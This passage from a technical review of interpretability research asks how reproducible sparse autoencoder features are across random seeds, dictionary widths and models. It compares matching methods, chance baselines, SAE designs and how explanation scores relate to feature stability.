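where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the two features' activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. It is 1 if the activations are always in proportion and 0 if the features are never active on the same token. For features that are rarely active, it is close to the ordinary correlation.

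Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Suppose one run has a single feature for a concept, while another divides the concept's occurrences evenly among four features with that same direction. Each of the four has a decoder similarity of 1 with the original, but an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. If a third run makes the same division, a feature from the second run will have the same direction as all four in the third but share tokens with only one, so directions alone can't identify which of the four is the match.

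Direction and activation similarity can also disagree when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that begin with L may be inactive on "lion" because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. The L feature's direction can stay the same while its activity changes. Conversely, two features that are always active together have an activation similarity of 1, even if their directions are at right angles.

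Suvorikova and colleagues handle divided features by allowing a feature to match several others. They weight each feature by its share of the SAE's total squared activity, then move the weights of one dictionary onto those of the other. Each unit of weight moved between features $i$ and $j$ adds $2(1-\rho_{ij})$ to a total, which they minimize together with a small extra term that spreads the weight more smoothly. In their idealized model of splitting, when a feature divides evenly into four, a quarter of its weight goes to each part. Heavily used features count for more in the total, whereas the matching rules above count every feature equally.

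Direction and activity seem to disagree infrequently for features that match well in small language models. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features by direction across TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, then checked the activations of the stable ones. For SAEs that keep 64 or 128 features active, the median correlation between a feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is good evidence that matching by direction usually pairs the right features, although half of the matched pairs had correlations below 0.90.

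Results from image models are less reassuring. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from the activations of an image encoder, separately removed its one-to-one match from another run, and compared how the encoder's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. The pass rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the encoder, the layer and the SAE's width. No pair passed when Li reassigned the matches at random among the same features, so the matching is clearly better than chance, but matched features often did not have similar enough effects to pass.

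Where the pass rate was lowest, 208 of the 512 pairs with decoder and encoder similarities both above 0.7 still failed the test. In a separate check, Li copied trained SAEs and moved the encoder weights among the features without changing any decoder direction. All 640 pairs in this check had a decoder similarity of exactly 1, and none passed.

The reason becomes clear from what the two features add at the layer where the SAE operates. Li shows that the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

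$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the ratio of the second feature's overall activity to the first's. Requiring this error to be at most 0.25 predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs. Whatever the value of $r$, the error cannot fall below $1-(c\rho)^2$, so a pair needs $c\rho$ to be at least about 0.87. Two features with a decoder similarity of 0.7 would fail even if they were active on exactly the same tokens. A match at the usual threshold therefore shows that two features are related, but a researcher who edits a model with one of them can't assume that the other would have the same effect.

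Li also tried replacing a feature with a sum of up to eight features from the other run. In the best setting, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,795, so the simple splitting of one feature into several explains few of the failures. The 12% pass rate comes from SAEs with about 552 active features per token, far more than the 64 or 128 in the language-model SAEs where Lim and colleagues found high correlations. Li's rates may not carry over to language models.

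### How similar are unrelated dictionaries?

Even two unrelated dictionaries will have some similar directions, because each feature is matched to the most similar of thousands of candidates. In a space with 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.06 above or below zero. But if a feature is compared with 1,024 random directions, the highest similarity will be about 0.2.

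A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found that most of their features were hardly more reproducible than random ones. They studied SynFlowNet, which builds drug-like molecules from purchasable materials. It is a GFlowNet, a model that builds objects step by step. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features on its 256-number activation vectors, using five seeds. The average similarity between a feature and its best match in another run was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. A small core of features was much more reproducible: 2.71% had a match above 0.5, a level no random pair reached, and 0.97%, or about ten features, had one above 0.7.

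Individual runs still contained features that were easy to describe. In one run, separate features were active almost only on molecules with iodine, chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Without the comparison with chance, a reader might mistake such features for a property of SynFlowNet and the 0.237 for modest agreement. A S and colleagues say claims about individual features should be limited to the reproducible core.

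Short training may account for some of the poor agreement. The SynFlowNet SAEs trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data). In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports cases in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of chance.

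Liu calculates the chance level from the mathematics of random directions, matching the measured values to within 0.03%, and reports agreement as a multiple of that level. The final agreement of 0.73 is 2.44 times chance. These multiples need careful interpretation because similarity cannot exceed 1, so a higher chance level lowers the maximum possible multiple. Identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance in Liu's small transformer, where chance is about 0.30, but 4.7 times chance with the SynFlowNet baseline.

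The directions in a trained dictionary may cluster, which makes random directions an imperfect baseline. Lim and colleagues therefore rotated the whole second dictionary at random. This keeps the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the first dictionary, and no rotated pair reached 0.7. They also tried replacing the fixed threshold with one that only 5% of comparisons with randomly chosen features would exceed. For SAEs with 256 active features, this raised the share of features with a match from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The fixed threshold was missing some matches that were better than chance, though a looser threshold also admits weaker resemblances.

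A rotation can still set the baseline too low if all the directions in both dictionaries lean towards the average activation vector. Rotating a dictionary also turns this lean away from the average, so the comparison would count the lean as agreement between features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show such a lean in the cluster centres that some SAEs use as starting directions. The average cosine between different centres was 0.362 for Pythia-160M, and fell to 0.002 when they subtracted the average activation before clustering.

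### What makes runs look more alike than they are

Two SAEs that start with the same weights may end up similar only because training moved neither far from those weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers with these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

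Brzozowski and Chung measured how large this effect can be while examining *archetypal SAEs*, which build each decoder direction from representative data points and which their inventors had reported to be more stable. Two archetypal SAEs normally begin with identical decoders, so they agree perfectly before training starts. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared starting directions, the average one-to-one similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on Pythia-160M and from 0.57 to 0.93 on the image model DINOv2. Archetypal SAEs scored lower on both, at 0.83 and 0.76. With different random starts, archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The experiments cover one layer of one language model and a single class of images, but they show that a high final similarity may come entirely from the starting point.

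Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the similarity between runs throughout training. If it starts low and rises, the data must be making the runs more alike. A measurement from a single point in training can still mislead. In Liu's experiments, restarting inactive features during training raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

The effect of training data order is harder to assess because most of the main studies kept the order fixed, including those by Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but someone repeating the work independently would probably also use a different order. Lim and colleagues expect that a shared order makes runs easier to match, and that this contributes to the average best-match similarity of 0.79 in their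 Pythia-70M SAEs. They did not train any SAEs on reordered data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

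## How many features return when only the random seed changes?

The share of features that return under a new seed, with the training text and its order held fixed, has ranged from under 2% to over 90%. Some of that range reflects real differences between SAEs, and some comes from counting different things. Most of the evidence comes from three studies.

### Three experiments

Paulo and Belrose released their results in January 2025, and the version published at ICLR in 2026 reports the same main rates. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text. They counted a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder comparisons matched it to the same partner. Under this strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. EleutherAI's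 blog post on the same work gives 53% for a Pythia-160M pair with the same layer, width and training data, which makes the 42% figure less certain.

They then trained seven more Pythia-160M SAEs, making nine. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. These failures must be concentrated in features that hardly ever return, because if every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would fail to return in all eight. More runs would probably still leave some features unmatched, since the unmatched share fits a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero.

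With more runs, researchers can estimate each feature's chance of returning. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of text for each. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. A feature's chance of returning averaged about 0.75. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52.2% of the features in this setting were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% returned in some runs but not others. Another table in the paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same layer and width, so small differences between settings deserve caution.

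Song and colleagues measured how similar whole dictionaries are across seeds. They trained seven SAE designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds per setting. The best TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds, the best TopK figure was 0.79. The paper summarizes these results as about 0.80.

### Why 30%, 0.75 and 0.80 are different quantities

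The 30% for Llama is the share of one run's features that have a strict match in one other run. The 0.75 for GPT-2 is an average of probabilities, but it is also a share. If $F$ is the number of features and $N$ is the number of other runs, then

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{number of features with a match in run } k}{F}.$$

A typical second run contains matches for 75% of the first run's features. This is much higher than the 30% in the other study, but the two studies used different models and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match.

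The stricter rule can greatly reduce the share of features that count as matched. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of rule to the same SAEs. In one setting, with SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, 48.3% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the figures were under 10% and under 2%. The effect on Paulo and Belrose's results was probably smaller, because encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in their SAEs. Still, the gap between 30% and 75% can't be attributed to the difference between Llama and GPT-2 alone.

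The 0.80 is an average similarity, so it doesn't show what share of features return. Song and colleagues sorted the 16,383 pairs from two Pythia-160M runs by similarity, and 2,743 fell below 0.58. At most 83% of the pairs could therefore reach the usual threshold of 0.7. If these two runs had the average PW-MCC of 0.82, a rough calculation from the same counts puts the share that reached the threshold between 54% and 83%.

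These figures also support different conclusions. A random feature from the Llama SAE has a 70% chance of having no strict match in a second run. For the GPT-2 SAE, that chance of having no match is about one in four on average, but many features return almost always and some almost never. A PW-MCC of 0.80 shows that two dictionaries are similar overall, but not how likely any particular feature is to return.

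### Which features return?

Features that are active more often tend to have closer matches. Song and colleagues grouped the paired features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they were active:

| Active tokens per million | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
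| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Average similarity rises from 0.514 to 0.964, but the groups at the two ends contain only 160 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Most features are in groups that average between 0.742 and 0.888. Similarity also varies widely within groups. The standard deviation in the second row is 0.295, so some rare features have nearly identical partners while others have no close match.

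These are correlations in a real model, where frequent features may differ from rare ones in other ways. Song and colleagues therefore made synthetic data with feature frequencies they set themselves. The data had 400,000 ground-truth features, and an SAE with 1,000 features again matched the frequent ones better across seeds. With only 80 or 160 features in the SAE, the relationship between frequency and matching was weak.

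Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2. Their unstable features were active on about 1,800 tokens per million on average, compared with 4,400 for stable ones. But Paulo and Belrose found a considerable number of orphan features that were active more often than features with matches in all eight other runs, so a researcher can't assume that a feature would return just because it is active often. EleutherAI's post suggests that different runs may divide up the same common concepts differently.

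Feature stability also depends on the SAE's layer. At a width of 16,384, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 21.9% of features as unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, but only 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers, with lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. They also found less overlap in wider SAEs.

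### More active features, longer training

When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps active, from 32 to 80 for GPT-2, the unstable share of features rose from 5.3% to 11.8% and the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds at higher $k$.

A smaller $k$ does not always make dictionaries more consistent, however. Song and colleagues tried six values from 20 to 640, and PW-MCC was highest at 20 on Pythia-160M but at 80 on Gemma-2-2B. In synthetic data with eight ground-truth features active in each input, SAEs recovered those features best when $k$ was also eight. Recovery fell sharply below eight and more gradually above it. With too few active features, an SAE has to merge or omit some ground-truth features, and with too many it can learn near-duplicates that vary between runs. The range tested on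 GPT-2 may lie above the best value for that model. Since nobody knows the right $k$ for a real language model, Song and colleagues recommend trying several values and measuring PW-MCC for each.

Longer training makes features more reproducible, but the gains slow. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, though more slowly. Many of the other 92% of features still belonged to the intermediate group, so they did not return every time. Song and colleagues also saw PW-MCC rise during training for all seven designs, and one was still improving when training ended.

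In language models, as in Liu's small transformer, an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, even 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as 500 million. Yet in BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, only 2.2% of features had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE. This rose to 16.9% with 25 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million. Explanation scores did not rise steadily with more data.

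This experiment changed the amount of data, and the SAEs may have shared their initial weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. A shared start tends to make SAEs more alike, so separate seeds might have produced even fewer matches.

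Changing the training loss can have a larger effect. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the strictly shared fraction of features rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the second figure counts only features that survived training. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 did. The penalty raised the number of shared features from at most about 330 to roughly 600, while removing nearly 90% of the dictionary. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

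### Are ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs?

A *ReLU SAE* sets negative values to zero and keeps most features inactive by penalizing total activity rather than fixing $k$. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They also cite earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs that found over 90% of features shared. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found ReLU SAEs much more stable.

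Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia-160M, the PW-MCC was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU, the lowest of the seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for ReLU. TopK also recovered ground-truth features better on their synthetic data, with an average similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.63. But each synthetic input contained at most three active features, and the TopK SAE was set to use exactly three, so the test suited TopK unusually well.

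The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict, since a share above a threshold can rank SAEs differently from an average similarity. But the two studies' ReLU SAEs also differed in how well they replicated. If the average similarity is 0.47, at most 68% of features can have a similarity of 0.7 or more, even if the rest have a similarity of zero. In the more stable of the two ReLU settings that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, 81% of features returned in at least 95% of runs. Two of those runs must therefore share at least 77% of their features on average, which is above the 68% limit.

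Reconstruction quality doesn't explain the conflict either, although it complicates the comparison. The table below reports *explained variance*, the fraction of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It also includes JumpReLU, a design that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
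| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

*SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, from Gerasimov and colleagues.*

With about the same number of active features, ReLU is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less well, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Worse reconstruction accounts for only part of ReLU's stability advantage on GPT-2. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features is more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, although their explained variance is almost the same. JumpReLU also matches the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features.

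Gerasimov and colleagues also improved stability with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. They pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that returned most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The method requires training several SAEs first, so it does not show that a single run can do as well.

Rare and inactive features are a more promising explanation for ReLU's poor result in the study by Song and colleagues. Many features in their ReLU SAEs were seldom or never active, and these had very low similarities. PW-MCC gives every feature equal weight, so if half the features in a dictionary were inactive and had similarities near zero, the average would be only about 0.47 even if the other half matched at 0.95. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that trains inactive features to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, so their ReLU SAEs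 may have had fewer inactive features. Recalculating PW-MCC for active features alone would test this explanation.

Tuning could also have affected the ranking. Song and colleagues reported each design at the setting with its highest PW-MCC, rather than comparing designs at the same sparsity. On Pythia-160M, TopK did best at the smallest $k$ they tried and ReLU at the largest penalty, so even sparser settings might have changed both results and narrowed the gap. On Gemma-2-2B, however, both designs did best at settings inside the range tested, and TopK still led by 0.22, which a wider search on Pythia-160M would not explain.

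The base models differ too. Both seed comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In their results, JumpReLU's PW-MCC was 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, so the base model could have a large effect, although the SAEs on Gemma were also four times as wide.

Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence for ReLU on Gemma-2-2B. With 50 million tokens, 47.3% of ReLU features had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE, against 28.9% for BatchTopK. But this comparison is between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, and the two designs may also have differed in width and sparsity. Some of the study's ReLU SAEs had 1,000 or more active features per token, while its BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160. To settle the dispute, someone would need to train both designs on the same model at the same sparsity, change only the seed, and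 report both the share of features that match and the average similarity, with inactive features counted separately.

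## Do features that fail to return still get good explanations?

Many features that fail to return under other seeds still get good explanations. Features that do return have higher explanation scores on average, but the two groups' scores overlap so much that a good score is weak evidence that a feature will return.

Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions of features from two of their Pythia-160M SAEs, testing each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average detection score was 0.72, and the middle half of the scores fell between 0.62 and 0.80. Features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had higher scores on average. Most features with a poor match in the other run had low or middling scores, but a considerable share of the features found in only one SAE scored high.

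A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, although its similarity to its partner was only 0.10. With 200 test passages, the standard error of such a score is about 0.02, so lucky guessing can't explain it. Another feature, for definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91 with a similarity of 0.27. Paulo and Belrose chose both features as extreme cases.

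In the same experiment, EleutherAI found that the features with the lowest explanation scores were the most active. Very active features also tend to return, so the link between score and replication could be stronger among equally active features than the plain averages indicate.

*Towards Universality* (2024), an older study that compared models with different architectures, gives a less favourable picture of features without counterparts. It includes a manual inspection of Pythia features that had little correlation with any feature in the other model, and describes them as mostly polysemantic, with no clear pattern. However, changing the architecture is a much harder test than changing the seed, and the inspection did not measure how many of the features had good descriptions.

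### How much does a high score raise the odds?

Suppose a second run contains 42% of the first run's features, as in one of Paulo and Belrose's comparisons. Suppose also, with invented rates, that 40% of shared features and 20% of orphan features score high. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a high-scoring feature is shared:

$$P(\text{shared}\mid\text{high}) = \frac{0.42\times 0.40}{0.42\times 0.40 + 0.58\times 0.20} = \frac{0.168}{0.284} \approx 0.59.$$

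Out of 1,000 features, 284 score high, and 116 of those are orphans. Shared features are twice as likely as orphans to score high. But the chance that a feature is shared, which is 42% overall, rises only to 59% with a high score and falls to 35% with a low one. A high score would make a feature 95% likely to be shared only if shared features scored high about 26 times as often as orphans.

Gerasimov and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B to describe and score features from one of their GPT-2 SAEs. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Each score comes from only 14 passages, so a ten-point gap in the judge's accuracy is enough to produce a ratio of this size. A judge gets all 14 right in 49% of tests if it is right 95% of the time, and in 10% of tests if it is right 85% of the time.

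A lower threshold separates stable from unstable features much less. Of the features that scored above 0.7, 6,547 were stable and 1,020 were unstable, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. The ratio in the whole dictionary was about 5.3 to 1, so scoring above 0.7 raised the odds that a feature was stable by a factor of only 1.2. The threshold is also easy to reach. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 passages were chosen because the feature was active on them, so a judge that always answered yes would score about 0.86.

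A perfect score is more informative. It raises the odds that a feature returns from 5.3:1 to about 24:1, although this calculation leaves out features that return in only some runs. The high odds also depend on stable features already being common in the dictionary. If only 30% of features returned and the ratio of 4.5 still held, a feature with a perfect score would have about a 66% chance of returning.

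### What kinds of description do unstable features get?

A description's wording is a better indicator of a feature's stability than whether its score passes 0.7. In the GPT-2 SAE, unstable features often had descriptions of surface patterns, such as the substring "Tor" at the start of words. Stable features more often had descriptions of how words work in a sentence, such as "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose.

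Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in descriptions that scored above 0.7:

| Word in the description | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The word "substring" in an explanation shifts the odds towards instability by a factor of 3.4, and "phrase" shifts them towards stability by a factor of nearly 8. Both effects are much larger than the factor of 1.2 from passing a score of 0.7. This makes sense because a judge can easily check whether a word starts with "Tor", so a description of that pattern can score perfectly, and the score doesn't show what kind of pattern it was.

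Even so, a keyword is a poor basis for rejecting a feature. Because stable features are far more numerous, about 740 of them had "substring" in their descriptions, compared with about 400 unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features using only their descriptions. They gave it 50 descriptions from each group, labelled 0 or 1 with no explanation of the labels, and asked it to label another 100. It labelled 88 of them correctly. The test set was half stable and half unstable, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. If GPT-5 were 88% accurate on both groups in the original dictionary, only about 58% of the features it labelled unstable would really be unstable.

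The method also needs labelled examples, which here came from training 96 SAEs. It could save work if the same cues applied to other models, but the experiment covered only one SAE on GPT-2.

### Does the link depend on the type of feature?

Evidence from a protein model suggests that such cues may not carry over. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. They used an *intruder test*, which needs no description of the feature. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one from a place where a different feature was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a feature passed if the judge was right at least half the time.

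They called a feature stable if its average similarity to its matches in two other runs was at least 0.5. Nine of the 17 stable features passed (53%), compared with eight of the 124 unstable ones (6.5%). This association is much stronger than the one in GPT-2, but nearly half of the features that passed were unstable because unstable features far outnumbered stable ones.

Much of the association seems to come from one type of feature. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and features that detect a particular amino acid are both easy to recognize and likely to return. Jedryszek and Crook identified the feature that best detected each of a set of known biological concepts. Across these features, accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with stability, but within each type of concept the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. The intruder test also favoured amino-acid features. A simple rule based only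 on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than the judge, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the judge also passed with the rule.

The choice of features probably also makes the association look stronger. An earlier comparison of stable and unstable features, matched by how often they were active, showed no difference. Jedryszek and Crook then focused on less active features, where a separate measure had suggested that stability would be more useful.

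Some of the most specific features were unstable. One detected the histidine in the three-amino-acid motif histidine–arginine–aspartate. It was active on nine of the 23 examples in the data and on no other histidine in the proteins that contained the motif. Four others were active at zinc-binding sites, and database annotations supported that description. All five had stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41, so a researcher who kept only stable features would have discarded them.

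In GPT-2, simple surface patterns were a sign of instability. But in Boltz-1, the features most likely to return were those that detect the identity of an amino acid, the simplest surface property. Frequency might explain the difference, because amino acids recur constantly while words that start with "Tor" are rare. A type of description linked to instability in one model may therefore not be linked to it in another.

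### Do matched features get matching descriptions?

If a feature returns in a second run, it should get a similar description. Song and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe paired features from two Pythia-160M runs and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10.

| Similarity of directions (rounded) | Average rating of the descriptions | Pairs in this range |
|---|---|---|
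| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 34 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 311 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 975 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 1,423 |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 13,640 |

The ratings rise steadily, which is good evidence that similar decoder directions usually correspond to similar concepts. But each row has only 20 pairs, and the last row combines loose matches with nearly identical ones, so we can't tell from it how similar the descriptions are near the usual threshold of 0.7.

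Matched features from SAEs trained on different amounts of data show the same pattern. In one moderately similar pair from Ghosh and colleagues, one description was of medical topics and the other was of mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both descriptions were of comparative adjectives and adverbs.

These comparisons measure whether two descriptions agree, not whether either is accurate. Two runs could produce the same vague description of a feature, and the pair would be rated highly even if both descriptions scored poorly on detection. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency does not guarantee interpretability.

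### Can replication improve without better scores?

A change in training can greatly increase replication with little effect on average scores. When Jedryszek and Crook added their weight penalty to SAEs on Pythia-70M, the shared fraction of surviving features rose more than tenfold, but the distribution of explanation scores stayed about the same.

The average in that comparison excludes features without valid descriptions. Of the 300 surviving features sampled from each SAE, all those from the ordinary SAE received valid descriptions, but 115 from the penalized SAE did not. The penalty therefore increased replication but also produced more features that the procedure couldn't describe.

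Gerasimov and colleagues got a different result with the SAE they built from the features that returned most often. Its average explanation score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for a standard SAE. This fits the tendency of stable features to score higher, but the gain was small for a dictionary selected for stability.

### How much could noisy scores hide?

A weak correlation between scores and replication doesn't prove that the underlying properties are weakly related, because measurement error also weakens a correlation. Suppose a feature's measured score is $X = T + e$, where $T$ is the average score it would get over many repeated tests and $e$ is random error. Let its measured replication be $Y = U + f$ in the same way. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add to the variances of $X$ and $Y$ but not to their covariance. The measured correlation is then

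$$r_{XY} = r_{TU}\sqrt{R_X R_Y},\qquad R_X = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(X)},\quad R_Y = \frac{\operatorname{var}(U)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)}.$$

$R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the *reliabilities* of the two measurements. Since $r_{TU}$ can't exceed 1, the measured correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$, apart from chance variation in the sample.

When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the test passages, the ICC for detection scores was 0.178 on Pythia-160M and 0.071 on Apertus-8B. If we use these values as reliabilities and assume that replication is measured perfectly, the highest correlation we could expect to observe between detection scores and replication is 0.42 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.25 for Pythia and 0.16 for Apertus. Replication also has measurement error, especially if a study checks only one other run. If its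 reliability were 0.6, a value we made up for illustration, the ceiling for Pythia would fall to 0.33.

More testing raises the ceiling. If errors are independent between draws, the average of $m$ draws has reliability

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}.$$

Ten draws would raise the reliabilities to about 0.68 and 0.43, and the ceilings to 0.83 and 0.66. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 200 passages, so noise probably doesn't explain all of their features that scored well but failed to return.

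This correction helps estimate how closely the two properties are related, but it doesn't help a researcher judge a particular feature, because the researcher has only the measured score, which includes noise.

Other measurements from a single run can predict replication fairly well. Lim and colleagues used six statistics to separate stable features, which returned in both of two other runs, from unstable ones, which returned in neither. A randomly chosen stable feature ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% using only how often a feature was active. The best single predictor, at 81.6%, was how close a feature's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours returned more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

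The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as on the one used to build it. On GPT-2 it reached 77.2% when the statistics were rescaled for that model, but only 41.4%, worse than guessing, when they weren't. None of the six statistics is an explanation score. Adding an explanation score to the predictor would show whether it contains information about replication that these statistics, which are easier to compute, don't.

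## What happens to features when the dictionary is widened or the model is changed?

Widening a dictionary replaces some features and adds new ones, so whether a feature appears can depend on the width the researcher chose. Findings about one model are also far more useful if they hold for others. Many features have close counterparts in other models, but the closest matches are mostly between very simple features.

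### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, a wider dictionary has several narrower features in place of one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on base64, which represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A wider SAE had three features instead: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary ASCII text.

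In *absorption*, a general feature doesn't activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. An example is the L feature mentioned earlier, which is inactive on "lion" (Chanin and colleagues, cited by Paulo and Belrose). The "lion" feature's decoder direction can include whatever the L feature would have added, so the SAE needs one active feature instead of two. The general feature remains in the dictionary, but its description leaves out these exceptions.

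### Moving features from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

If wider SAEs only split features, a narrow SAE would already contain all the information in coarser form. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, at widths from 768 to 98,304. Their method, *stitching*, adds one feature from a wide SAE to the output of a narrow one:

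$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{narrow}} + z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

They also adjust the constant offset slightly. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had the feature's information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

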